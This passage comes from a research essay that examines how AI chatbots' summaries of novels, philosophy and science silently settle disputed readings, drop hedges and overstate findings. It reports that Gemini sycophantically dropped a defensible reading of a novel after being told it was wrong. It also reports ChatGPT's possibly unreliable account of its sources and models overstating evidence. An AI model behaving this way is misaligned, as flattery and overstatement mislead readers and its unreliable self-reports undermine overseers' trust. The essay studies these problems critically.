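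The evaluators also seem to have settled some open questions themselves. Two women, Mrs. Poulter and Mrs. Dun, are talking on a bus when White writes that "she" had a relentless conviction, and that her knuckles would have shown white on the rail if she had not been wearing gloves. Both chatbots took "she" to be Mrs. Dun. Delmonte and colleagues count this as an error because White mentions Mrs. Poulter's glove earlier. But Mrs. Dun has just spoken, and she grasped the rail a few lines earlier, so many readers would agree with the chatbots.

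When the researchers told Gemini it was wrong, it replied, "You are absolutely correct!" and abandoned a defensible reading. The challenges that Hershcovich and colleagues propose would test for this behavior.

A figure called Memory sits down in a chair in front of a mirror. Delmonte and colleagues think Memory is Waldo's mother, so they mark Gemini right for saying so and ChatGPT wrong for treating Memory as a separate character. But Waldo has put on his mother's old dress by this point in the novel, so a reader could also take Memory to be Waldo. ChatGPT's more literal summary left that reading open.

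### Case study: Roberto Bolaño's *The Savage Detectives*

In the blog post *The Savage Detectives VI*, a scholar who teaches Bolaño's novel describes asking the free version of ChatGPT ten questions about it. The novel follows two poets, Arturo Belano and Ulises Lima, who search for a vanished poet called Cesárea Tinajero. The scholar apparently didn't supply the text, so the questions mainly tested what the model could recall, including any criticism it had memorized. But the first question asked for the plot, and people often get summaries of famous books this way.

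The scholar thought the plot summary was mostly reasonable and that some of ChatGPT's later interpretations would have improved a class discussion. But the summary left out Amadeo Salvatierra, who gives the poets the information that sends them on their journey. ChatGPT also made plain errors when the questions became more detailed. For example, it placed Lima's last appearance in Europe, but in the novel he is last seen in Mexico City.

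ChatGPT also invented an ambiguity, which is the opposite of silently settling one. It wrote that Belano goes to Africa, "often read as Liberia or Angola, though the novel is oblique". According to the scholar, the novel states clearly that he is in both countries. A summarizer that hedges everything can also mislead readers, by making plain facts look disputed.

When asked last about its sources, ChatGPT replied that it had drawn on general knowledge of the novel and its criticism. It described its answers as "a coherent, recognizable strand within Bolaño criticism" and acknowledged that it hadn't emphasized other strong readings, including feminist and queer ones. The scholar commented that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned them at all.

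This is a clear example of silent settlement, although it happened in a conversation and not in a summary of a supplied text. A model's account of where its answers came from isn't reliable, and ChatGPT may have just been giving an agreeable reply. But whether or not its account was true, the first answer went beyond the plot to propose what the novel means overall and left out other readings. Someone who stopped there would have had no reason to think that critics read it in other ways.

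## Why might a model favor the best-known reading?

Models sometimes favor familiar interpretations, as ChatGPT did with *The Savage Detectives* and other models did in Foster and colleagues' test. This could happen for at least five reasons. A model may rely on information about a book from its training data, give some chapters too much weight, or produce its most likely output too often. It may also drop qualifications as it condenses a text, and its training may have rewarded definite answers.

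An explanation has to cover both why a model settles an open question and why it settles it in favor of the best-known reading. A model that shortens "the governess says that she sees a ghost" to "the governess sees a ghost" has settled whether the ghost is real. But it could have done that even if most critics thought she was deluded, so shortening alone doesn't explain why the model favors the best-known reading. Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations on summaries of disputed texts, so all of the evidence is indirect.

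### Remembering instead of reading

A model's training data probably includes many essays and study guides about *The Turn of the Screw*. If the model drew on them even when a user supplied the novella, its summary would tend to repeat the dominant reading.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 famous books both from memory and from the full text. The models received only the title and author for the memory summaries, while for the others they received the whole book and were told not to use anything they already knew about it. Each model wrote five summaries of each kind per book, and both models then judged which summary was more complete in all 25 possible pairings of a memory summary with a full-text one. A book scored 25 if the memory summary always won and −25 if it always lost.

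On average, summaries written from the full text beat those written from memory for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. Memory summaries did better for a few books. Gemini's scored between 19 and 25 for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, although GPT-4.1's scored between −3 and −25. Memory summaries also won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses*. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, so its result for that book may be due more to poor reading than to good memory.

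Models can evidently summarize some famous plots from memory. That doesn't show that they use memory when they have the full text, because a good summary could then come from the book or memory. The judges also compared the summaries only on completeness, and the prompts ruled out literary analysis, so the scores don't measure how the summaries handled disputed meaning.

There is some evidence that models do use the text. *Attention Flows* also compared summaries written with and without the full novel. When models had only the title and author, about 23% of their sentences matched no chapter of the book, compared with 5% to 7% when they had the text. This rules out the possibility that models ignore the book entirely, but they could still take the events from the text and the interpretation from memory.

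A model's memory of a book may also include other versions of the story. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models to summarize 50 books from memory and told them to ignore film and television adaptations. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 produced a summary of Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* that Coronado-Blázquez thinks was clearly based on the Amazon television series.

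The published evidence for this is thin, consisting only of notes by Llama 3.1, which rated DeepSeek-R1's summary of *The Man in the High Castle* 1 out of 10. According to the notes, the summary featured an amateur scientist who invents a time machine, which happens in neither the novel nor the series. The notes also say the summary omitted a film called *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, but that is a book in the novel and a film only in the series, so Llama seems to have mixed up the two versions itself. DeepSeek-R1 also had no text to work from, so the case can't show that a model's memory overrides the text it is given.

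Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, came closer to testing that. They asked models how much they believed various scientific claims, and found no meaningful relationship between those beliefs and how the models' paraphrases changed the certainty of the claims. This counts against one way that prior knowledge could affect a summary, although a belief about a scientific finding is quite different from a remembered interpretation of a novel.

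Strong evidence shows that models can recall famous books, but only weak evidence suggests that recall overrides a text they are given. Recall is still an appealing explanation because it would account for why a model adopts the familiar reading rather than another.

### Too much weight on the ending

*Attention Flows* compared 5,400 model summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries. Nine models each summarized every novel four times, with or without the full text and with or without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries.

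The team measured where in the novel the material in each summary sentence came from, on a scale from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The Wikipedia summaries averaged 0.54. The models averaged 0.56 to 0.57 with the full text and 0.53 without it, so having the book made them stress the later chapters more. The difference between people and models is only about one chapter in a novel of average length (32 chapters), but several models, including GPT 5.4, concentrated noticeably on the very end. GLM 4 and Llama 4 Scout were exceptions to the general pattern.

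Larger models stressed endings more, so this problem may not disappear as models improve. A model can overemphasize a book's ending even when it covers the book thoroughly. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters, while the human summarizers skipped 22%.

The team also examined Qwen 3.5 9B's attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Across four novels, 63% of the time, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the summary sentence described. For *Carmilla*, a short novel, the figure was 86% or 95%, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, it was 25% or 33%. Long books seem to make it harder for this model to draw on the right chapter, though four novels and one small model are limited evidence.

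Models' tendency to emphasize endings is fairly well documented, but the idea that it leads them to treat a disputed reading as settled is speculative, because the study didn't measure interpretation. In James's novella, the best evidence for the ghosts is in chapter V and Mrs. Grose's protest is in chapter XX, while Miles dies in chapter XXIV. A summary that devoted most of its words to his death might leave out both earlier scenes. Readers would then have less evidence for either side, but the summary wouldn't necessarily favor the better-known one. Emphasizing the ending could favor the dominant reading only if the ending supported it, as the endings of many novels may do.

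### Producing the likeliest output too often

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature leaves the probabilities as they are at a value of 1, and lower values make likely tokens even more likely.

Suppose a model could summarize James's novella in three ways, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, and the squared probabilities add up to 0.46.

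| Summary | Probability at temperature 1 | Squared | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ghosts are real | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| The governess is deluded | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| The question is open | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If 100 people each asked for a summary, about 78 instead of 60 would get the ghost reading, and only two would learn that the question is open. At a temperature of 0, all 100 would get the ghost reading.

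Treating a reading as one unit is a simplification, because temperature applies to each token separately, many wordings can express the same reading, and early word choices affect later ones. The real shift could be larger or smaller than in the table.

The example also assumes that the most likely summary takes a side. If the most likely summary reported the dispute, a low temperature would make that summary more common. This could well happen with James's book, which is famous for its ambiguity. The risk of a one-sided summary is probably greater for books whose plots are better known than the disputes about them.

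Researchers have found this kind of concentration in models' book reviews too. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared reviews by people with reviews by five fairly small models. For each of 100 books, they sorted human reviews into five groups by their mix of topics and opinions, then checked how many of the groups other reviews fell into. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the groups on average, while the models' reviews covered 28.5% to 51.6%, depending on the model and the prompt.

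A model can mention almost everything and still lack variety. When Majer and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 to write as a different person each time, its reviews mentioned 97.9% of the individual points that people made but covered only 33.8% of the groups. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased every model's coverage of the groups, but Gemini's rose only from 28.5% to 29.1%.

Lack of exposure to other readings probably isn't the reason. Majer and colleagues estimated that a collection of web pages used to train OLMo, one of the model families, contained about 150,000 reviews from Goodreads, a book review website. But a mix of opinions in a review isn't the same as an interpretation of a text, and nobody expects one summary to include every reader's opinion.

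In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) examined which human responses models fail to match. They gave five small open-weight models tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it in meaning. In the fan fiction task, the models covered 40% of human passages at temperature 0.3 and 53% at temperature 1, while an equal number of passages by other people covered 89%. The gap was widest for the most unusual responses. When the models' outputs were pooled, each added model helped less, so someone who consults several chatbots may not find many more readings than someone who consults one.

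This is good evidence that models favor typical responses when they write freely, but a summary leaves them less freedom because it has to follow the source. Models also don't always favor typical responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, output sometimes varies more than the human writing it is meant to match.

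### Hedges that disappear in repeated merging

In hierarchical merging, a qualification reaches the final summary only if every round of summarizing keeps it. If each of three rounds keeps a qualification with a probability of 0.8, the chance that it reaches the final summary is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so almost half of the qualifications would be lost.

The 0.8 is an illustration, and the true figure may be lower. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, studied how three models summarized medical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The summaries mentioned only 50% to 55% of the conditions and findings that the team tracked. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, while 38% to 42% became definite statements. When the models were instructed to preserve uncertainty, the share that kept it rose to 56% to 63%.

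If three rounds each kept only 45% of hedges, about 9% would survive. The real share is probably higher, because a hedge that survives one round may be more likely to survive the next. Also, more than a third of the phrases Du and colleagues tracked were flat negatives, such as "no" and "denies", so their results aren't only about doubt.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran texts through Gemini 3.0 Flash 100 times, telling it each time to pass on the important parts. In a short news article, hedges had a half-life of one round. At that rate, an eighth would survive three rounds, but the article contained only two hedges, so this estimate is rough.

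Another text, which presented three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data, is more like a disputed book. After 100 rounds, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, with most of the loss in the first 20 rounds. Only 59% of the final versions still acknowledged that every approach involved trade-offs. In a separate experiment with political arguments, the stronger ones remained while weaker but valid ones disappeared. If the same happens to interpretations, merging could favor one reading over another, though the one that remains might be the best supported rather than the best known.

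Errors don't always build up steadily. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times. With sentences from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. A calculation that applies the same loss to every round therefore fits the radiology reports better than the scientific findings.

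Models can also add caution. When Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners, the hesitant ones became more confident and the overconfident ones less so, until all expressed moderate confidence. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), teams of models wrote reports on 43 products, and the reports that could go back for revision had more hedges than those that couldn't. The instructions may matter a lot, since a model asked to check a draft has more reason to add a caveat than one asked to shorten it.

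There is strong evidence, some of it from actual summaries, that models lose hedges in a single rewrite, but the evidence that these losses accumulate over repeated rewrites is mixed. Lost hedges also can't fully explain a preference for the best-known reading. In James's novella, dropping "she says" always supports the reading that the ghosts are real, because it is the governess who reports them. In another book, dropping "perhaps" could just as easily present an obscure theory as fact.

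### Training that rewards a definite answer

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the language model will learn to hedge less.

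Reward models seem to favor direct answers over hedged ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. The models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when it was the hedged one.

People's preferences may also favor familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes earlier research showing that people who rate answers tend to prefer those to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference could help explain why a model chooses the dominant reading, whereas most other evidence about training concerns only how decisively it chooses.

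Replacing human judges with models might not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favor text they can easily predict. It also finds that later training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when judging.

Some developers deliberately penalize hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method for image captions that sets a limit on uncertain phrases based on the caption's length. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop a model from earning high scores by hedging everything. That is reasonable for captions, since it is usually clear whether a photograph shows, for example, a dog. But the same rule would discourage accurate uses of "perhaps" in a summary of a novel whose meaning is disputed.

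Instructions may not be enough to reverse these habits. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models that were told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and were allowed not to answer. They rarely used that option reliably, even when the penalty was large. Belem and colleagues gave models three instructions, including one to preserve a text's certainty. The models then no longer raised certainty much more often than they lowered it, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

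Another possibility is that models don't understand hedges very well. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe predictions with words such as "likely" or "highly uncertain". The models generally chose the same words each time, but those words matched the numbers poorly, especially for uncertainty. Du and colleagues found a better result with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correctly classified medical hedges into five levels 78.4% of the time. Yet in ordinary summaries it preserved the level less than half the time, so it often failed to keep hedges it could recognize.

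Genre could also be responsible. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the confident style of science journalism and apply it to cautious findings. People also usually write plot summaries as flat statements in the present tense, so a model could drop "she says" just by imitating them.

Direct and fairly strong evidence shows that preference training discourages hedging, but most of it comes from questions with correct answers. Nobody has shown that this training makes models choose one reading when they summarize a disputed text.

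### How to separate the causes

Researchers could start by comparing how models summarize famous books and unpublished stories. They could commission stories that each leave one important question open, and check that competent readers defend both answers. If models settled such questions in famous books but left them open in the new stories, recall of the best-known reading would be a likely cause.

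New stories might differ from classics in length, style and difficulty, so obscure books from the same period would make a clearer comparison. *OWL* (2025) found that models recalled passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and other well-known books very well but had almost no success with less prominent ones. A forgotten Victorian ghost story would resemble James's novella, but a model would recall little of it.

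An even better test would be to alter a famous book, for example by rewriting chapter XX of *The Turn of the Screw* so that Mrs. Grose also sees Miss Jessel. If a model still wrote that only the governess sees the ghosts, it would either be relying on memory or have missed the scene. Asking it directly about the scene would help to tell which.

Each of the other causes would need a different change.

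| Possible cause | What researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Replace the famous text with an altered copy | Summaries repeat the original version |
| Weight on endings | Move an important scene from the middle to the end | Summaries adopt the reading that the scene supports |
| Concentration | Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | The most common reading becomes more common |
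| Lost hedges | Use three rounds of merging instead of a single pass | Qualifications disappear from one round to the next |
| Training | Compare the same model before and after preference training | It settles more questions after training |

With 100 summaries at each temperature, an increase from 60 to 78 in the number that adopt the ghost reading would be unlikely to happen by chance. But the result would apply only to one book and one model. A convincing study would need to use dozens of disputed texts and test some of the causes together, since repeated merging, for example, might remove hedges mainly when the model has already learned a familiar reading.

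Training would be the hardest cause to isolate, because a model changes in many ways between its early and final versions. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) would allow a more controlled comparison. It rewards a model for correct answers and for stating its confidence accurately, using the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 at 50% confidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model this way and another for correctness alone, then have both summarize disputed books. Because the method requires questions with correct answers, the experiment would test whether the habit of stating confidence accurately carries over from those questions to literature.

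OLMo would be a practical choice for these experiments because researchers could check which criticism of each book its public training data includes. But Majer and colleagues tested small versions of it, and the strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently.

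## What happens to disputed meaning in philosophical works?

A summary of a philosophical work can get every name and date right and still misrepresent its meaning. The summarizer has to work out who holds each view, whether the author means it, how the premises support the conclusion and what the technical terms mean. Scholars often disagree about these things, and a summary can present one interpretation without mentioning the disagreement.

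### Voices, irony, arguments and terms

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), three characters argue about what people can know of God, and Hume is not one of them. Cleanthes argues that the order in nature shows that God designed it, and Philo attacks this argument. The narrator, a pupil of Cleanthes, decides at the end that Cleanthes came closest to the truth. Many scholars think Philo speaks for Hume. A summary that begins "Hume argues that the design argument fails" may therefore be right, but it presents an interpretation as something the book states, so "Philo argues" would be safer.

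After attacking the design argument for most of the book, Philo says that even a careless thinker can see purpose in nature. Some readers think he means it, and others suspect irony or a fear of offending believers. A summarizer can leave the question open by writing "Philo finally says that he accepts design" instead of "Philo finally accepts design," which assumes he is sincere.

A summary can also change how an argument fits together. Many summaries of René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641) would include "I think, therefore I am", but the six meditations don't contain that sentence. Descartes writes there that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it. The famous version comes from his other writings, and its "therefore" makes his existence an inference from his thinking. Scholars disagree about whether he thought he was inferring his existence or simply saw that it was true.

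Technical terms often look like ordinary words. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant calls the objects we perceive in space and time "appearances", which a summarizer might take to mean how things look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* uses a rainbow to explain the difference between the everyday sense and Kant's. In everyday terms, the colored band is an appearance and the water droplets are what is really there, but in Kant's main sense the droplets are appearances too, because they are in space. A summary in which science reveals what lies behind appearances would therefore misrepresent Kant.

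### Two worlds or two aspects?

Kant argues that space and time are only the forms in which people perceive things. Things in themselves exist independently of anyone's perception. We can think about them but can't know them, although Kant also holds that they affect us. He calls this theory transcendental idealism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars probably agree less about what it means than about any other major question in interpreting Kant.

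One dispute about Kant is whether appearances and things in themselves are different things. Allison (2011), in *Transcendental Realism, Empirical Realism and Transcendental Idealism*, sets out the two usual readings. On the two-world reading, a tree is one thing and whatever thing in itself it depends on is another. On the two-aspect reading, which philosophers have long associated with Allison, there is only the tree, considered either as it appears to us or as it is in itself.

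The two-world reading has strong support in the 1781 text. Kant writes that outer objects are "nothing other than mere representations of our sensibility", and that if he took away the thinking subject, "the whole corporeal world would have to disappear". Things in themselves would remain, since they don't depend on us. It is hard to see how a tree, which would disappear, could be the same thing as a thing in itself.

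But Kant also defines transcendental idealism as the doctrine that appearances are "to be regarded as" representations and not as things in themselves. This sounds like advice about how to consider objects rather than a claim that there are two sets of them. He says introspection shows him only how he appears to himself, not how he is in himself, and he presumably means the same self in both cases. In the preface to the second edition (1787), he says the object should be taken in two senses, as appearance and as thing in itself.

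Each side can explain some of the other's evidence. A two-aspect reader can say that without us nothing would be left in space, though the things themselves would still exist. A two-world reader can say that the preface uses "the object" loosely. *Two Worlds and Two Aspects* (2015) calls this a "textual stalemate" and tries to combine the readings. It proposes that things in themselves are distinct from appearances, but that we can still regard them both as they are and as they appear.

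Here is how readers from each camp would probably respond to three short summaries.

| Summary | Two-world reader | Two-aspect reader |
|---|---|---|
| Things in themselves cause the objects we experience | Accepts | Rejects |
| Things in themselves are the objects we experience | Rejects | Accepts, with a qualification |
| Kant distinguishes things in themselves from the objects we experience | Accepts | Accepts |

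Changing "cause" to "are" changes which interpretation of Kant the summary supports, because a cause is normally a different thing from its effect, so "cause" implies two things. An ordinary faithfulness check would probably pass the "cause" version, since Kant does say that things in themselves affect us. But a two-aspect reader would say that the tree affects us and therefore appears to us, which involves only one tree. A summary saying that things in themselves "affect us" would follow Kant without taking a side.

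"Distinguishes" is acceptable to both camps, although it may still suggest two separate things to someone who has never heard of the dispute.

People were settling disputed questions about Kant in short accounts long before language models did. Christian Garve wrote the first published review of the *Critique*, and J. G. H. Feder substantially revised and shortened the review before it appeared in 1782. It presented Kant's theory as a familiar kind of idealism, close to George Berkeley's, in which physical objects are collections of ideas in our minds. Kant was furious and published a reply, but this reading, a form of phenomenalism, became the default for generations. It fits easily with the two-world reading, since a tree made of our ideas can't also be something that exists independently of us.

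The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the review uncharitable and partly mistaken, but also finds a real basis for its interpretation in Kant's text. Other early readers took Kant the same way, so it isn't clear how much the review contributed to that reading. Still, someone who knew only the review would have had little reason to suspect that Kant would reject its interpretation.

### What philosophers think Kant and Hume meant

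The 2020 PhilPapers Survey roughly measures how much philosophers disagree about such questions. Its organizers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer, leaving out anyone who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it.

| Philosopher | More common answer | Less common answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | One world: 45.4 | Two worlds: 34.9 | 20.1 |
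| Hume | Naturalist: 54.9 | Skeptic: 36.5 | 15.8 |
| Plato | We know only the Forms: 52.8 | We also know concrete things: 28.2 | 19.2 |

"One world" corresponds to the two-aspect reading. A summary that adopted this reading without saying so would contradict about a third of those who answered, compared with nearly half for the two-world reading. Neither reading has a majority, and the more popular one today is not the one most of Kant's early readers took for granted, so which reading counts as dominant depends on the date.

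Respondents classified Hume as a skeptic, who mainly doubts that we can justify our beliefs, or a naturalist, who mainly explains how human nature produces them. They could choose more than one answer, and 66 people chose both. Hardly anyone chose both readings of Kant. A summary could therefore describe Hume as a skeptic and a naturalist without contradicting itself, but combining the two readings of Kant would take a much more careful explanation.

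The survey is good evidence that the disagreement is real and extends beyond a few people with unusual readings, but it doesn't show which reading is right. Hirsch would say that what Kant meant doesn't depend on a vote, and most of the roughly 720 people who answered the Kant question were probably not Kant specialists.

### Models as readers of philosophy

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how faithfully models summarize philosophical works. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, survey how scholars could use models to interpret texts. They warn that models trained mainly on contemporary writing may "flatten or misrepresent" the concepts of earlier periods, and they urge these fields to build their own benchmarks. The warning is plausible, particularly for a word like "appearance", but they base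 it on an analysis of how models work and did not test summaries.

The closest thing to such a test may be *Selective Reception* (2026), a study of Jewish mysticism. It concerns later commentators on Nachmanides, a medieval rabbi who hinted at secret meanings in the Bible. Two experts independently judged whether statements about these commentators' views were correct, and agreed only weakly. One difficulty was a choice of verb, similar to the one with Kant. A commentator might "identify" a divine attribute with a sefirah, one of the ten emanations of God, or merely "associate" the two, and deciding which he did requires interpretation.

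Models were not a reliable substitute for the experts. On the statements both experts agreed on, Claude Opus 4.6's judgments matched theirs moderately well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly did. Gemini produced all of the study's published scores, so the study uses them only to compare systems with one another.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* (2026) also tests models on disputed meaning, by having them identify the legal philosophy in judges' opinions. It instructs them to judge only the reasoning in the opinion and not to rely on the judge's reputation. This rule would also suit summaries of Kant, since a model may remember a great deal of commentary on him. But a second rule discourages neutral answers, allowing them only if the evidence is absent, balanced or contradictory, or too weak to support any inference. A summarizer that followed the second rule might turn a slight tendency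 in the text into a definite position.

Translators have to decide what technical terms mean. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested models on the medical and philosophical Greek of the ancient physician Galen. Experts scored 60 translations, rating Gemini slightly above Claude and well above ChatGPT. They weren't sure how heavily to penalize mistranslations of terms whose meaning is uncertain, so they discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The resulting scores are more consistent, but they don't show where the experts first disagreed.

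Researchers have also trained models to imitate particular philosophers. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026), a review of how models are used in research, describes a comparison between a model's writing and that of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. Experts could tell the two apart more often than chance, but less reliably than expected. This suggests that a summary could misattribute a view to Dennett and still sound right, even to some people who know his work. It isn't evidence that a model could summarize his books well, because sounding like him is different from reporting his arguments correctly.

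Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* describes a more informal experiment, in which Kelly Truelove trained a model on the writings of Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out the philosophy of Epicurus. Truelove asked the model what Epicurus would have thought of several modern thought experiments. One was the experience machine, which could give someone any experience they wanted, though none of it would be real. The model's answer was that Epicurus would probably refuse to enter.

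This answer is defensible, but Epicurus thought pleasure was the highest good, so someone could also argue that he would accept. In the PhilPapers Survey, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine. We can't tell from a single answer whether the model worked out an Epicurean position or expressed today's usual answer in Epicurean language.

Philosophers argued about the experiment in the comments. Will Roberts thought the answer showed no concern for understanding Lucretius's arguments. Kenny Easwaran replied that an objection can be good wherever it comes from, because readers can evaluate it for themselves. His point is persuasive for readers who want help thinking about pleasure, but a summary of Epicurus is wrong if it credits him with an argument he never made, even a good one.

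### Overgeneralized science

The closest effect that researchers have measured is in summaries of scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether they made broader claims than the originals. Most of the summaries were based on a set of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

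They counted a text as generalized if its claims about results included at least one of the following:

- A generic claim, which applies to a whole category without saying how many members it covers, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A claim in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied.
- A recommendation, such as saying that doctors should offer a treatment.

For example, one abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary broadened the claim by changing "was associated" to "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the original texts made the broader claims, not whether those claims were true.

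Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized claim were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The models varied widely, and summaries by Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the originals. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a generalized claim for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of those abstracts contained such a claim. The models received either a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, or an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

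| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized claims more likely for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

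Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%, perhaps because a model's most likely wording for a scientific abstract is cautious.

For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles, but the odds of a generalized claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. For instance, if 20% of the experts' summaries contained such a claim, about 55% of the models' would. The comparison holds the models to a high standard, because press officers or journalists might generalize more than specialists writing for doctors.

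The coding is also strict, since a single change from "was" to "is" is enough to label a whole summary as generalized, even if the summary hedges the claim. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a much better result from an ordinary check, in which two annotators rated 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions and found 91.7% fully supported by the paper and none unsupported. Models can evidently be accurate about what a study did while overstating how widely its findings apply.

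### Do newer models still overstate?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 study on newer models, but two related studies suggest that the problem remains. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. Only 6% of the people chose the plain "XYZ is an effective treatment", while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers. Most people preferred "This study suggests that", as did DeepSeek in 56% of its answers. However, models might not follow these stated preferences when they summarize.

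*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports on them. A judge model scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the evidence in the cited documents, with 3 or more counting as materially overstated. On one set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact numbers are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge model's scores of 3 or more.

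In this study, Claude Sonnet 5 overstated 61% of its conclusions when it had only its web searches. The share fell to 44% when it was told to match its claims to the evidence, and to 25% when it was also given the full text of the documents it had cited. It had originally opened only 2% of those documents. A specific instruction about the strength of claims may work better than a general request to avoid inaccuracies, but the models and tasks were too different to compare directly.

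Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more overstatement when a question presupposed a choice, such as which of two methods is more promising. Someone who asks a model "Did Kant believe in one world or two?" also presupposes a choice.

### How far does this carry over to philosophy?

The 2025 study's coding wouldn't work well on philosophy. Philosophers mostly write in the present tense and make general claims without quantifiers, so Kant's own text would count as generalized on almost every page. The errors also differ, because changing "was associated" to "is associated" broadens a claim, while changing "are" to "cause" in a summary of Kant replaces the claim with a different one. The study therefore provides little evidence that models would favor one reading of Kant over the other.

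This evidence better supports the prediction that models would drop phrases that limit a philosophical claim, such as "on this assumption", "for all we know" or "Philo replies that". These phrases limit a claim much as "among adults with obesity" does in a medical abstract. Dropping one can sometimes settle a dispute over meaning. If a model shortened Kant's "to be regarded as mere representations" to "are mere representations", it would remove some of the best evidence for the two-aspect reading.

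Researchers could test this by listing such phrases in a philosophical text, having models summarize it and counting how many of the phrases remain. They would also need Kant scholars from both camps to judge whether the summaries favor one reading. Hershcovich and colleagues recommend keeping an expert's own uncertainty separate from disagreement between experts. The average would be the same for two scholars who are certain of opposite readings as for two who each think the readings equally likely, but only the first pair would show that Kant's readers disagree.

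## What happens to disputed meaning in laws, debates and policy documents?

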